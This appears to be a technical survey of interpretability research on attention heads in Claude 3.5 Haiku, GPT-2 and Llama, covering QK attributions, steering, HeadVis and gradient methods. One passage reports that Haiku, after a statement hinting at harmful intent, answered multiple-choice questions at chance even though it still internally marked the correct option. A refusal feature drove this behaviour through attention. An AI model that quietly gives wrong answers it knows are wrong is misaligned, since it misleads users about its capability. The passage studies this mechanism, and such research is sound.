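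Kamath and colleagues tested their account by steering, which means scaling a feature's activation by hand. They reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings, about 3 to 10 percent of all heads. They left the values intact, so a head that still attended to "Sally" would still have copied the name. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. This is a better test of an attention explanation than the interventions on frozen graphs, because attention could change and was the only thing the steering altered directly.

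Kamath and colleagues had to steer a strikingly large number of heads, 3 to 10 percent of the total, which would be 30 to 100 in a model with 1,000 heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer compensates by starting to attend there. When they froze the patterns of all the heads they were not steering, they got the same effect by steering fewer than half as many heads. This fits their suspicion, though they did not study it further. Such compensation would also mean that disabling a single head could change very little even if the explanation of its score is correct.

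The earlier step, which moves "Aunt" information onto "Sally", turned out to be simple. The graph has many edges between the two tokens, but most of them connect an "Aunt" feature to a feature for "the last token was Aunt", and nearly all the strong edges run through the same heads. Those heads' scores come mainly from "first name" features on the query side interacting with key-side features that are active on titles like "Aunt" and "Mr."

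This cannot be the full explanation. If a text mentions Uncle Bob, Mr. Jones and Aunt Sally, a first name would match all three titles, but "Sally" has to attend to "Aunt", the title just before it. Something about position presumably determines which title is selected, but Kamath and colleagues left that question open.

A variant of the prompt shows several interactions at work at once. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". Two feature pairs stand out in the attention to the earlier "Sue":

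| | Key: "token after Mary" | Key: "name of aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" | strong | weak |
| Query: "name of aunt or uncle" | weak | strong |

Because the other two entries are weak, the score can't come from a single comparison of one query direction with one key direction. If it did, each entry would be a query number times a key number, and the two diagonal entries would have the same product as the other two. If both strong entries were 4, for example, the weak ones would have to multiply to 16, so at least one of them would be 4 or more. Neither is large, so the table has a rank of at least 2, and the two matches contribute independently.

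Kamath and colleagues call even this a dramatic oversimplification. They saw several other interactions, including one between the query-side constant and general name features on the key side. By the reasoning above, that interaction raises the attention scores of names regardless of the query.

### Opposites

Haiku answers "grand" (big) when asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small). The graph computed with frozen attention had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", but it didn't show how one turned into the other. Researchers at Anthropic had guessed that certain heads invert the meaning of what they copy, but they couldn't confirm this or explain what would determine when such heads act.

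Kamath and colleagues used head loadings to find that a limited set of heads carries these edges, and the QK attributions suggested at least two mechanisms behind the attention. Suppressing "opposite" features on the query side made "grand" much less likely, and Haiku began to predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "faible" (weak). Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. So these heads act partly because the query position encodes that the sentence asks for an opposite. Frozen graphs leave out this kind of query-side influence.

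### How Haiku finds the right option

In the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the missing step was how the model picked out option B. The heads that carry the answer attend to option B because of "correct answer" features on the key side. These interact with query-side features that indicate that a multiple-choice question needs answering, and with the query-side constant. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the heads always favour correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options.

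The researchers supported this by steering "correct answer" features on the key side. They suppressed these features on the tokens of option B, and in further runs also injected them into option A or option C, to see how the model's answer changed.

We know why the heads attend to the option marked as correct, but only roughly how the model marks it. The "correct answer" features seem to depend on features at "1945" that represent the year as the end of the war, and on "end of World War 2" features at the question's tokens. But error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens, so the graph doesn't show how the model combines the two.

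Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, reports a later experiment that used the same method on 129 questions with two options each. Haiku answered all of them correctly. When a preceding statement suggested that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about the same as guessing.

The model still appeared to recognise the right answer, as "correct answer" features were more active on the right option in 93 percent of cases. But the heads often attended more to the wrong option, so the cause was not a later step reversing the choice after the heads had attended to the right option as usual.

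The usual positive interaction was still present in the QK attributions, but a query-side feature associated with refusing a request and offering an alternative interfered by interacting negatively with "harm detection" features on the key side. In a typical head of this kind, the interaction strength of that pair was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. The same query feature had almost no interaction with "correct answer" features.

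Suppressing this one refusal feature restored accuracy to 93 percent. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is strong evidence that the feature acts through attention. On the key side, an equal penalty on both options cancels out in the softmax, so the harm features can change the answer only if they lower the right option's score more. As expected, raising these features on the wrong option brought accuracy back up to 81 percent, but lowering them on the right option did not consistently help. Anthropic suggests that the model's assessment of harm may be spread over many features and layers, and notes that error terms also interact with the refusal feature.

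The blog post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues against "correct answer" features as a general explanation of multiple choice. Each position in a transformer can draw only on earlier positions, so if the options come before the question, nothing at an option's own tokens can mark it as correct. Yet some models do well on such prompts. On one set of questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model got 91.8 percent right with the options first, compared with 98.6 percent with the question first. In three combinations of Llama 3 model and question type, the heads that contributed most directly to the answer were nearly identical for the two orders.

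The argument from word order shows that models must have some other method for prompts that put the options first. The evidence from shared heads is weaker, because the same head can attend for different reasons. Ge and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 Small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the model predicts "Mary", and it still does if the first two names are swapped. The same heads are involved both times, but the features are completely different. In the original order, "Mary" has a feature for a name that follows "and", while in the swapped order it has one for the main person in the text.

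The post acknowledges that a "correct answer" circuit might use the same heads as the circuit for options-first prompts. Its results come only from Llama models, while the steering experiments were on Haiku. QK attributions for both prompt orders in the same model would show whether the key-side features change while the heads stay the same.

### Checking whether a statement fits

Told to answer yes or no, Haiku responds "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if "yellow" is replaced with "red". In their most unexpected result, Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model does this by recalling that bananas are yellow and comparing this with the stated colour.

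Tracing each answer backwards showed that "Yes" came from "correct answer" features, which received input from a feature for plausible properties of things. "No" came from features for false statements about equalities, which received input from a feature for discordant statements. The plausible-properties feature was active only on the yellow prompt, and the discordant-statements feature only on the red one.

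One step further back, the difference almost disappeared. On both prompts, the strong inputs came from features on the word "banana", some for bananas and some for nouns in general. The exact set varied a little between prompts, but that variation didn't explain why one prompt led to "plausible" and the other to "discordant".

The heads that Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads carried the information from "banana" on the yellow prompt, while another group, the discordance heads, carried it on the red prompt. The QK attributions, with the query at the colour word and the key at "banana", showed why. A yellow feature paired with a banana feature raises the attention score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, and a red feature paired with a banana feature does the reverse.

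Invented numbers can illustrate how this produces an answer. Suppose each head divides its attention between "banana" and a neutral token that scores 0, and that the colour and the fruit together either raise or lower the score on "banana" by 2.

| Stated colour | Concordance head's weight on "banana" | Discordance head's weight on "banana" |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Red | 0.12 | 0.88 |

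The concordance head's OV circuit turns information from "banana" into the "plausible property" feature, and the discordance head's OV circuit turns it into the "discordant statement" feature. The head that attends more to "banana" therefore has more effect on the answer. The heads can copy almost the same information in both cases, because the result of the comparison is encoded in how much each head attends.

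This is why a frozen graph cannot explain the answer. It would show "banana" features leading to "plausible property" on one prompt and "discordant statement" on the other, so opposite conclusions would have nearly the same sources. The colour determines which heads attend, but the graph has no edge for that influence. A list of head loadings would show only that different heads were involved, so the feature pairs are needed to show that those heads were comparing a colour with a fruit.

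Kamath and colleagues tested this on the yellow prompt by raising one red feature and lowering one yellow feature in the query-side input to these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" even with moderate steering. Scaling the output of a single head of either type could also flip the answer, and scaling several heads together had a stronger effect.

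Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues tentatively suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that all these checks must pass for a "Yes", whereas one clear mismatch is enough for a "No". Similarly, a person can reject a seven-digit answer to 24 × 4 without working out the product.

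The eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads, as one would expect if concordance heads respond to a match and discordance heads to a mismatch. This evidence does not depend on the feature dictionary, but it is only suggestive, as eigenvalues were for induction heads.

The same heads also appear to check arithmetic. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" if the 5 is changed to a 6. At "23", a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5 is active on the query side, and it interacts with the feature for "5" or "6" at the second number. The interaction raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores when the second number is 5, and does the opposite when it is 6.

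The model seems to recognise that 18 and 23 are five apart and check whether the number between them is a 5. Again, there was no clear sign that it first works out the sum and then compares it with 23. The check is a kind of subtraction, but the model can judge the sum without producing the answer. Kamath and colleagues note that this agrees with work on open models that found separate mechanisms for computing an answer and for validating one. The evidence for the sum consists of attention patterns and attributions, while their steering experiments on these heads used the banana prompt.

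### What a list of pairs leaves unexplained

A QK attribution explains the score for one head and one pair of positions, so by itself it leaves out how positions compete for attention. Kamath and colleagues can compute the attributions for every position, including the negative ones, which makes it possible to see why other tokens received less attention. But they have no automatic way to pick out the inhibitory effects that mattered, so someone has to find them by reading through the lists.

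The evidence also comes from few prompts. Apart from the 129 questions about harm, there are only about half a dozen short examples and small variations on them. The researchers chose several of these because they already had a hypothesis to test. Steering confirms that the features they identified matter on those examples, but it doesn't show that the list for another prompt would be as readable.

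The names given to heads also don't describe everything they do. Kamath and colleagues label each head by its role on the prompt they are studying, and say they generally don't expect it to play only that role on other text. Collecting more examples may not fix this. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *HeadVis* that attributions for individual examples can all look sensible and still miss a limit on when the head attends.

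## Four attention heads examined across the full range of text

Kamath and colleagues started from a prompt and looked for the heads that mattered to it. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues instead started from individual heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku and examined what each one does across a broad body of text, using HeadVis, a browser for attention heads that they built. They describe four heads in detail, and the analysis went smoothly from start to finish for only one of them.

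The browser displays samples of text with a head's attention marked on them. The code that Luger and colleagues released groups the samples into ten bands by how strongly the head attends. It ignores the first token of each text, where many heads put their attention when nothing matches. HeadVis can also list the feature pairs that contribute to a single attention score. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced versions for 37 open models on the website Neuronpedia, covering more than 36,000 heads.

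### How one task can mislead

A feature pair contributes to an attention score only when both features are active, so studying a head on only one kind of prompt leaves most of its W_QK unexamined.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. This was a sensible way to find heads that track line width, and they found some. But the experiment could not show what those heads do at a date or in the middle of a long word, because that behavior does not affect where a line should end.

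Studying a head on a narrow task can also suggest the wrong purpose for it. On the prompt about John and Mary at the store, one head in GPT-2 Small lowers the probability of the right answer, "Mary", so researchers called it a negative head. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, studied it on general web text and found that it usually helps. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a repeat of "love". The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its probability, which raises the probability of "war". It does the same thing on the "Mary" prompt, where repeating the name is correct.

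### Induction by sound

HeadVis gives each head an induction score, the average weight the head puts on the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. Olsson and colleagues measured this on repeated random tokens, and Luger and colleagues measure it on ordinary text. Induction heads appear throughout Haiku. Those in early layers mostly match identical tokens, while those in middle layers match more loosely. The score counts only exact repeats, so it misses much of the looser matching.

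One of the looser heads responds to rhyme. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Literal induction cannot explain this, because "gleam" has not appeared before. In the QK attribution, the top pair is a query-side feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a key-side feature for a line break that follows an "ee" sound. In literal induction, the query side would represent "the current token is X" and the key side "the token before this one was X". Here, the two sides match on a sound instead of a token. The head also performs literal induction, attending from the end of "I'm" to whatever followed an earlier "I'm".

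Its OV circuit copies as usual. When the attended token is a line break, the circuit promotes a line break as the next token, so all of the looseness is in the QK circuit. A graph with frozen attention would show one line break leading to another, but it would not show that rhyme was involved.

Other heads of this type match words across languages, match opposites, or match the first items of two lists. One matches "aunt" with "uncle", much like the match on names of aunts and uncles that Kamath and colleagues found on the Aunt Sally prompt.

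### One head with three jobs

In an early layer, one of the line-width heads attends from each line break to the one before it. With help from character-counting heads in the previous layer, it computes the length of the line between them. In other text, Luger and colleagues saw the same head attend between the two pieces into which Haiku's tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999, for example from "776" back to "1" in 1776. They also saw it attend between the pieces of a long word, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours cover most of the examples they looked at.

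A head that performs several unrelated behaviours is polysemantic. These three behaviours might really be one, since in each case the head attends back to the start of a line, a number or a word. To check whether the head processes them differently, Luger and colleagues took the pairs of tokens for which its output was largest. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to plot the query vectors, the key vectors and the outputs separately in two or three dimensions. They coloured the points by simple rules about the tokens, such as "a three-digit number directly after a 1". In all three plots the behaviours formed separate clusters.

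They use such plots to generate hypotheses, not to test them, because the plots can mislead. A query affects the score only through its dot product with keys, so two clusters of queries may lie far apart along a direction that no key uses, and the head would treat them alike. Behaviours may also differ only along directions with little variation, which the plot leaves out. Nor can separate clusters establish that behaviours are unrelated. A literal induction head tested on three different words would produce three clusters, because each word has its own vectors, even though the head follows the same rule every time.

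A more direct test would be to build three heads, one for each behaviour, and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output. Luger and colleagues propose this experiment but have not run it.

### The years after 1986

In the years behaviour, which looks like the simplest of the three, the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Luger and colleagues found this limit by running through the years in a fixed prompt. On individual examples, QK attributions pair a query-side feature for the current three digits with a key-side feature for the token "1", which fits a head that joins the two halves of any year from 1000 to 1999. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed the limit, and they don't explain it.

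The limit was easy to miss because an attribution breaks down the score for one chosen pair of tokens, and people usually choose pairs where the head attends. Such samples are unlikely to reveal where it fails to attend. The suffixes "776" and "990" activate different query-side features, and each of these has its own interaction with the feature for "1", so we can't infer anything about 1990 from a sensible attribution for 1776. The missing years are only 13 out of 1,000, but modern text mentions them very often.

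So the explanation of each example can be correct without giving a rule that works for new ones. This was easy to fix here because a year is a number and one can try all of them, but most of what a head responds to can't be listed that way.

### Polysemantic heads with and without superposition

Neurons in MLP layers are often polysemantic too, but a neuron always writes the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active it is. If it responds to both cats and contracts, later layers receive the same vector in both cases and need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish the two. In this arrangement, called superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons.

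Luger and colleagues point out that a head does not need this help. What it writes is W_OV x_j, which can point in many directions depending on what is at the attended position. The line-width head could write information about years along one set of directions and information about line lengths along another, and later layers could read each without consulting any other head. The same is possible on the QK side. Suppose that

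W_QK = u_1 v_1^T + u_2 v_2^T + u_3 v_3^T

where the u's are perpendicular query directions and the v's are perpendicular key directions. A query that lies along u_1 produces a score only with keys that have some component along v_1, so the other two comparisons stay out of the way. The head then has three jobs and no interference between them.

A head can therefore be polysemantic with or without superposition. Luger and colleagues have not determined which is true of the line-width head. This matters in practice because a head without superposition could in principle be split on its own, while a behaviour shared among several heads requires analysing all of them together.

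Polysemantic heads are probably common. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90 percent have several unrelated roles. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of each layer's heads. For each head, they then took the ten features it contributed to most and judged by eye whether these were related.

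That estimate depends on how one counts roles. An SAE feature writes a single direction, so one behaviour with many possible outputs is split across many features. In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of separate features of the form "the next token is X by induction". These are easy to recognise as one behaviour because induction already has a name, but ten dissimilar features of an unnamed behaviour could easily be mistaken for ten roles.

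### A head that selects more than answers

Luger and colleagues encountered this problem with one of the heads that pick out the correct option in a multiple-choice question. None of the text examples where the head is most active was a multiple-choice question. Such questions are rare in ordinary text, so it would be odd for a model to use a whole head only for them. The attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what else the head does, and PCA showed a continuous cloud with no clusters.

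Feature pairs were more informative. In the multiple-choice case, a query-side feature for being about to answer interacted with a key-side "correct answer" feature. The pairs had a similar form on a sentiment classification prompt and a dialogue between two speakers. The key-side features marked some content as relevant, and the query-side features indicated that the model was about to produce that kind of content. In each case, the OV circuit copied the content at the attended position. However, the examples had no features in common. For instance, the multiple-choice query feature was never active together with the sentiment key feature.

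This could be one behaviour or many behaviours with a common template. To investigate, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights, W_K, and looked for other features that W_K maps close to it. A feature with direction d at the key position contributes q^T W_K d to the score of a query vector q. If W_K sends two features to vectors that point the same way, their contributions are in the same proportion for every query, and the head's QK circuit cannot distinguish them, however different they are in the residual stream.

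Most of the closest features marked content as relevant in ways unrelated to multiple choice, and they were nearly perpendicular to "correct answer" before the projection. The query side gave a similar result. In the same test on a years feature in the line-width head, the nearest features were all about years.

This favours a single behaviour, though closeness alone would be weak evidence. If the projections of the dictionary's 10 million features were random directions in a 128-dimensional key space, the nearest one would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.44 with any feature we chose. The important evidence is that the nearest features have a recognisable theme, which is a human judgement.

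Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head does one thing, but they say they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and, more seriously, have no description of the behaviour precise enough to test. A literal induction head also uses different features for every word it matches, but we call it one behaviour because the rule "find the token that followed the last copy of this one" covers every case, and anyone can check it against new text. "Find the relevant content" is too vague for such a check because it fits nearly any example of attention that makes sense. With a sharper description, they could have another model flag every sample that doesn't fit.

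### Comparisons that need many dimensions

Luger and colleagues suspect that the answer-selection head has a single behaviour of high rank. Such a behaviour may involve too many comparisons to describe one at a time, so it would remain hard to explain even if polysemantic heads were split up and each behaviour perfectly isolated.

A QK circuit of rank 60 adds up 60 elementary comparisons, and the weights do not even determine what they are. Leaving aside rotary embeddings, we can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix M and W_K by the inverse of M's transpose:

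(M W_Q)^T (M^(−T) W_K) = W_Q^T W_K

Every attention score stays the same, but each of the 60 comparisons is now different, so labelling the rows of W_Q and W_K one by one would be a waste of effort.

Gurnee and colleagues found a comparison in several dimensions that one can nonetheless describe in a sentence. To end lines in the right places, Haiku has to detect when the number of characters in the current line, c, is getting close to the line width, w. If the model stored each number as a length along a single direction, a rank-one comparison could only multiply them. The product c × w keeps growing as the line gets longer and has no peak where the two numbers match. With two dimensions, a peak is possible. Store c as a point on a circle at angle θc, store w at angle θw, and the dot product of the two points is

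cos θc cos θw + sin θc sin θw = cos(θ(w − c))

Over less than a full turn of the circle, this is largest when w and c are equal. If W_QK also rotates one of the points, it is largest when w exceeds c by a fixed amount.

Haiku does much the same with more dimensions. Its representations of character counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variation. Gurnee and colleagues describe "boundary heads", whose QK weights rotate this curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. These heads then attend to the previous line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the width.

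A QK attribution for such a head lists pairs of features. The first pair Gurnee and colleagues saw matched "the current character count is 35 to 50" with "the previous line was 40 to 60 characters long". That pair is accurate, but at another line width the list contains different pairs, and none of them describes the general comparison. Gurnee and colleagues call this fragmentation a "complexity tax". They avoided it by guessing that the features were pieces of a continuous quantity and then measuring that quantity directly. They could do this because they knew the quantity was a number of characters, whereas nobody knows what to measure for "content that is relevant here".

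Luger and colleagues think most attention behaviours may need only two to six dimensions, a range in which researchers have had some success. Others may need nearly as many dimensions as the head has. They know of no high-rank behaviour that anyone has described in a way that holds up across the full range of text, and they list finding such a description as an open problem.

### Attending to the odd one out

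The last of the four heads, in a middle layer, attends mostly between names of places, people and teams. Luger and colleagues could not tell from text samples what connected these names. They found a clue in a passage about basketball, where the head attended to "Kidd" from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. They then wrote their own sentences. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, but not to Modrić, who did. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

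For a systematic test, they generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all are in a certain country, when one is actually elsewhere. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance.

To show how this works, Luger and colleagues used the head's weights to compute its query vector for each country in one short sentence and its key vector for each city in another. They subtracted the average from each set to isolate what is specific to each place, then measured how closely the query and key vectors align.

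| Vectors compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country's query and keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| Country's query and keys of cities elsewhere | +0.01 |
| Country and its own cities in the residual stream | +0.17 |

A country and its cities have somewhat similar representations in the residual stream, and the head's weights turn that similarity into a lower attention score. The near-zero value for other cities suggests that the head lowers the scores of cities in the country rather than raising the scores of cities outside it. The softmax then shifts weight to the cities outside. If five cities start with equal scores and four of them lose 2, the fifth goes from 20 percent of the weight on the cities to 65 percent, though its own score hasn't changed. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

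The results on natural text were messier. Some samples had nothing to do with places, and others had attention among places in the same region with no odd one out. Knowing the rule for controlled sentences did not let the researchers sort these samples, although they had been able to sort the samples for the line-width head. They think they have isolated part of what the head does with places.

In one especially puzzling sample, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The reason appeared in the QK attribution, where the largest contribution came from pairing an Ivory Coast feature at the query with a Zambia feature at "a". The passage described a trip to Zambia, and the Ivory Coast was the only other country it mentioned.

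If the earlier rule applied, a query about Zambia should not attend to that word. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. It was 0.10 with Lusaka, the Zambian capital, and the median for 51 other African countries was 0.27. This supports the suppression of matching places, but most of the fall from 0.87 also happens with a typical third country, so a mismatch with Zambia cannot be the whole reason that "Ivory" attends so strongly.

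Another head carried the Zambian feature to "a". The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues looked for heads that attended from "a" to that word, and found one in an earlier layer whose OV circuit writes the same Zambian features. Induction uses the same arrangement, in which one head prepares the keys for another. Disabling the earlier head would test the connection directly.

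In an attention plot, this would appear as attention to the word "a", which is true but misleading, because by the middle layers a position may hold information unrelated to its own token, and the head may be attending to that information.

### Turning examples into rules

A rule for a head is useful if it predicts what the head does on text that wasn't used to find the rule. McDougall and colleagues had a testable rule for the head that suppresses repeats: the head attends to words that earlier layers are predicting, then lowers their probability. They first checked the weights and found that, for 95.7 percent of the vocabulary, a query that predicts a token scores higher with that token than with any other.

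They then deleted everything the head does outside the rule. They kept its output from only the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and only the part of that output that lowers those tokens' probabilities. Across general web text, this preserved 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

With the restriction on attended tokens alone, 95.2 percent of the effect remained, so nearly all of it comes from words that the model is already predicting. The test kept the head's own attention weights on the surviving tokens, so it doesn't show how much weight each will get, which a full account of the QK circuit would have to explain. McDougall and colleagues say they cannot explain exactly when or how strongly the suppression acts.

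Writing rules by hand for each head takes a long time. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, generated them automatically for GPT-2 Small, using interactions between query-side and key-side features. Under a typical rule, an output feature is active at "then" if "If" came earlier. They tested the rules on new text and found that about 100 rules per feature describe most output features well, though that is still a lot to read. The fit was worse in later layers. The test was also fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate texts where a feature was most active from texts where it was inactive, and texts with intermediate activation were left out.

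They also found rules that depend on something being absent. One feature is active on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address. If "twitter" appears in the text, it draws the head's attention away and the feature weakens. The texts that activate the feature most strongly don't contain "twitter", so reading them gives no reason to suspect the exception. The years after 1986 stayed hidden for the same reason.

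In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) showed a language model examples of a head's attention and had it write a Python program to predict the head's pattern from the text, without using features. On new stories, the programs written for GPT-2's heads overlapped with the true patterns by 46 percent on average, where 100 would be a perfect match. The average was 28 percent for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Choosing the best program for each head from the whole collection raised these averages to 61 percent for GPT-2 and 67 percent for TinyLlama. In the paper's main comparison, the best programs scored 69 percent for GPT-2, 74 percent for TinyLlama and 79 percent for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

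These scores need careful interpretation because many heads attend mostly to the first token. If a head puts 90 percent of its weight there, a program that always chooses the first token shares 0.9 of the weight, and the two patterns together cover 1.1, so the overlap is 0.9/1.1, or 82 percent. The program does not account for the other 10 percent of the head's weight, which may be the part that matters. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many high-scoring programs are simple and that a substantial fraction of heads score below 60 percent.

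They also replaced the heads' own attention with the programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by as little as 16 percent. In TinyLlama, however, up to about a quarter of the heads, switching them off raised perplexity no more than replacing them did, so the first heads replaced may have been contributing very little.

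A program that reads only the text also has no access to the features at each position. To predict the attention from "Ivory" to "a", it would have to encode that "chikumbuso" is Zambian and that an earlier head had moved this information to "a".

Researchers can also predict a model's behaviour without knowing its cause. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks where several rules fit the training data perfectly but give different answers on other kinds of input. They could predict which rule a model would follow on those other inputs using only its attention patterns on inputs like the training data. When they disabled parts of the models, they found that some of these patterns suppressed the rule they predicted.

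## Softmax competition and the tracing of causes in GPT-2

The usual way to find what causes a model's behavior is to remove a part and see what changes. This can fail in an attention head because the softmax compensates by moving weight to other positions. Removing a part that supplies half of a head's output may therefore change almost nothing.

### When two keys carry the same information

Suppose a head can attend to 20 tokens. Two of them score 10 and the other 18 score 0, so each of the two gets about half the weight. Suppose they also have the same value vector, perhaps because both are mentions of one name. If we ablate one key so that its score falls to 0, the other token's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.999, and the head's output barely changes. The same happens if we ablate only the other key. Each key therefore looks unimportant when tested alone, but ablating both cuts the name's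 share of the weight to 10 percent.

Gradients do no better here. Write c_j for how much the output rises per unit of weight on position j. The derivative of the softmax, given earlier, then leads to

rise in output per unit of s_ij = A_ij (c_j − sum over k of A_ik c_k)

The bracket is the difference between what position j supplies and the average of what the head already receives. If both tokens supply the same name, these two quantities are nearly equal, so the gradient is close to zero.

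Gradients also fail when only one token scores 10, because that token then has 0.999 of the weight and the softmax is saturated, or nearly flat. Ablation gives the right answer in this case. In the table, c is 1 for tokens that carry the name and 0 for the rest.

| | Weight on the name | Gradient for one score | Weight after ablating one key | Weight after ablating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token scores 10 | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.05 | – |
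| Two tokens score 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0002 | 0.999 | 0.10 |

In *GIM*, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) call the two-token case attention self-repair. To look for it in real models, they selected queries for which several positions contributed substantially to the output, then ablated the two largest scores separately and together. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects, as expected if each position compensates when the other is ablated. They measured this within the attention calculation, so later layers could not compensate.

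### Two corrections to the gradient

In 2024, AtP*, by Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, already addressed saturation by improving on attribution patching, a fast method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing part of a model's computation with its counterpart from another prompt. When that part is a query or a key, AtP* calculates the new attention weights instead of assuming that they change in proportion to the score. It uses the gradient only for the steps that follow.

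This correction would capture the drop from 0.999 to 0.05 in the first row of the table. It can't help with the second row, because AtP* estimates the effect of a single replacement, and when two keys are redundant that effect really is close to zero.

GIM, short for gradient interaction modifications, changes how the gradient is calculated. The model runs normally, but for the gradient calculation GIM recomputes the attention weights at a higher temperature, dividing every score by a constant (Edin and colleagues used 2) before taking exponentials. Weight then spreads to positions that carry other information, and the bracket moves away from zero. In the two-token example, the formula gives about 0.03 instead of 0.0002. GIM also treats the model's normalisation factors as constants and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities, such as a query and a key.

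Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters and on six datasets. They ranked the tokens in each input by importance and replaced them with spaces one after another, starting from the top. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly. They then repeated this from the bottom of the ranking, where a good one leaves the output nearly unchanged. These are the average relative falls for LLaMA-3.2 1B on FEVER:

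| Method | From the top (higher is better) | From the bottom (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient times input | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| AttnLRP, an earlier set of modified gradient rules | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| GIM | 0.62 | 0.26 |

GIM had the best scores in most combinations of model and dataset, though its lead over AttnLRP was often small, and AttnLRP sometimes scored higher. On Qwen-2.5 1.5B, for example, AttnLRP scored 0.61 from the top on FEVER and GIM scored 0.51. In ranking internal components instead of tokens, GIM did best in the early layers of LLaMA-3.2 1B. In later layers it was slightly behind integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over many steps between a baseline and the input.

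Replacing tokens cumulatively is a fair test for redundancy because two redundant tokens are both replaced early if both rank high. But the results don't show that GIM performs better because it handles self-repair. Edin and colleagues note that a higher temperature also changes gradients in other ways. It made some rankings worse for Qwen-2.5 1.5B, for which they have no firm explanation.

Edin and colleagues argue that a part can deserve credit even if the output would have been the same without it. They use Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad in which two soldiers fire at once. Either shot alone would have killed the prisoner, and both soldiers are responsible. They would give no credit to a part that starts contributing only after another is removed. In the two-token example, both keys were already supplying the name, so both get credit. A third mention with a score of 5 would get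 very little, because it had well under 1 percent of the weight until the others were removed.

### Priorities among keys

That third mention is a backup, and a head might have backups by design. It could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B". Suppose A scores 8, B scores 4 and the other 18 tokens score 0. After the softmax, A gets 98 percent of the weight and B gets 2 percent. If a token that scores 0 replaces A, B gets 74 percent. Large gaps between the scores are enough to produce this behavior, so the head doesn't need to represent the "if" separately.

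Studying one pair of positions at a time can't reveal this priority, because the score on B is the same in both texts. Finding it requires comparing scores across positions in many texts, or removing A and seeing where the attention weight moves. One common default is the first token, which many heads attend to when nothing else matches. It is still unknown how many heads have a more elaborate order of priority.

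A simple ranking has limits because the score on B depends only on the query and on B. A head can lower that score in response to something elsewhere in the text only if an earlier layer has written the information into the residual stream at the query's position or at B's. The best-studied circuit in GPT-2 depends on earlier layers doing this.

### Heads that change other heads' queries

The earlier task about John and Mary is called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small has to return the name that appears once, not the one that appears twice, so a head that only attended to names would not be enough.

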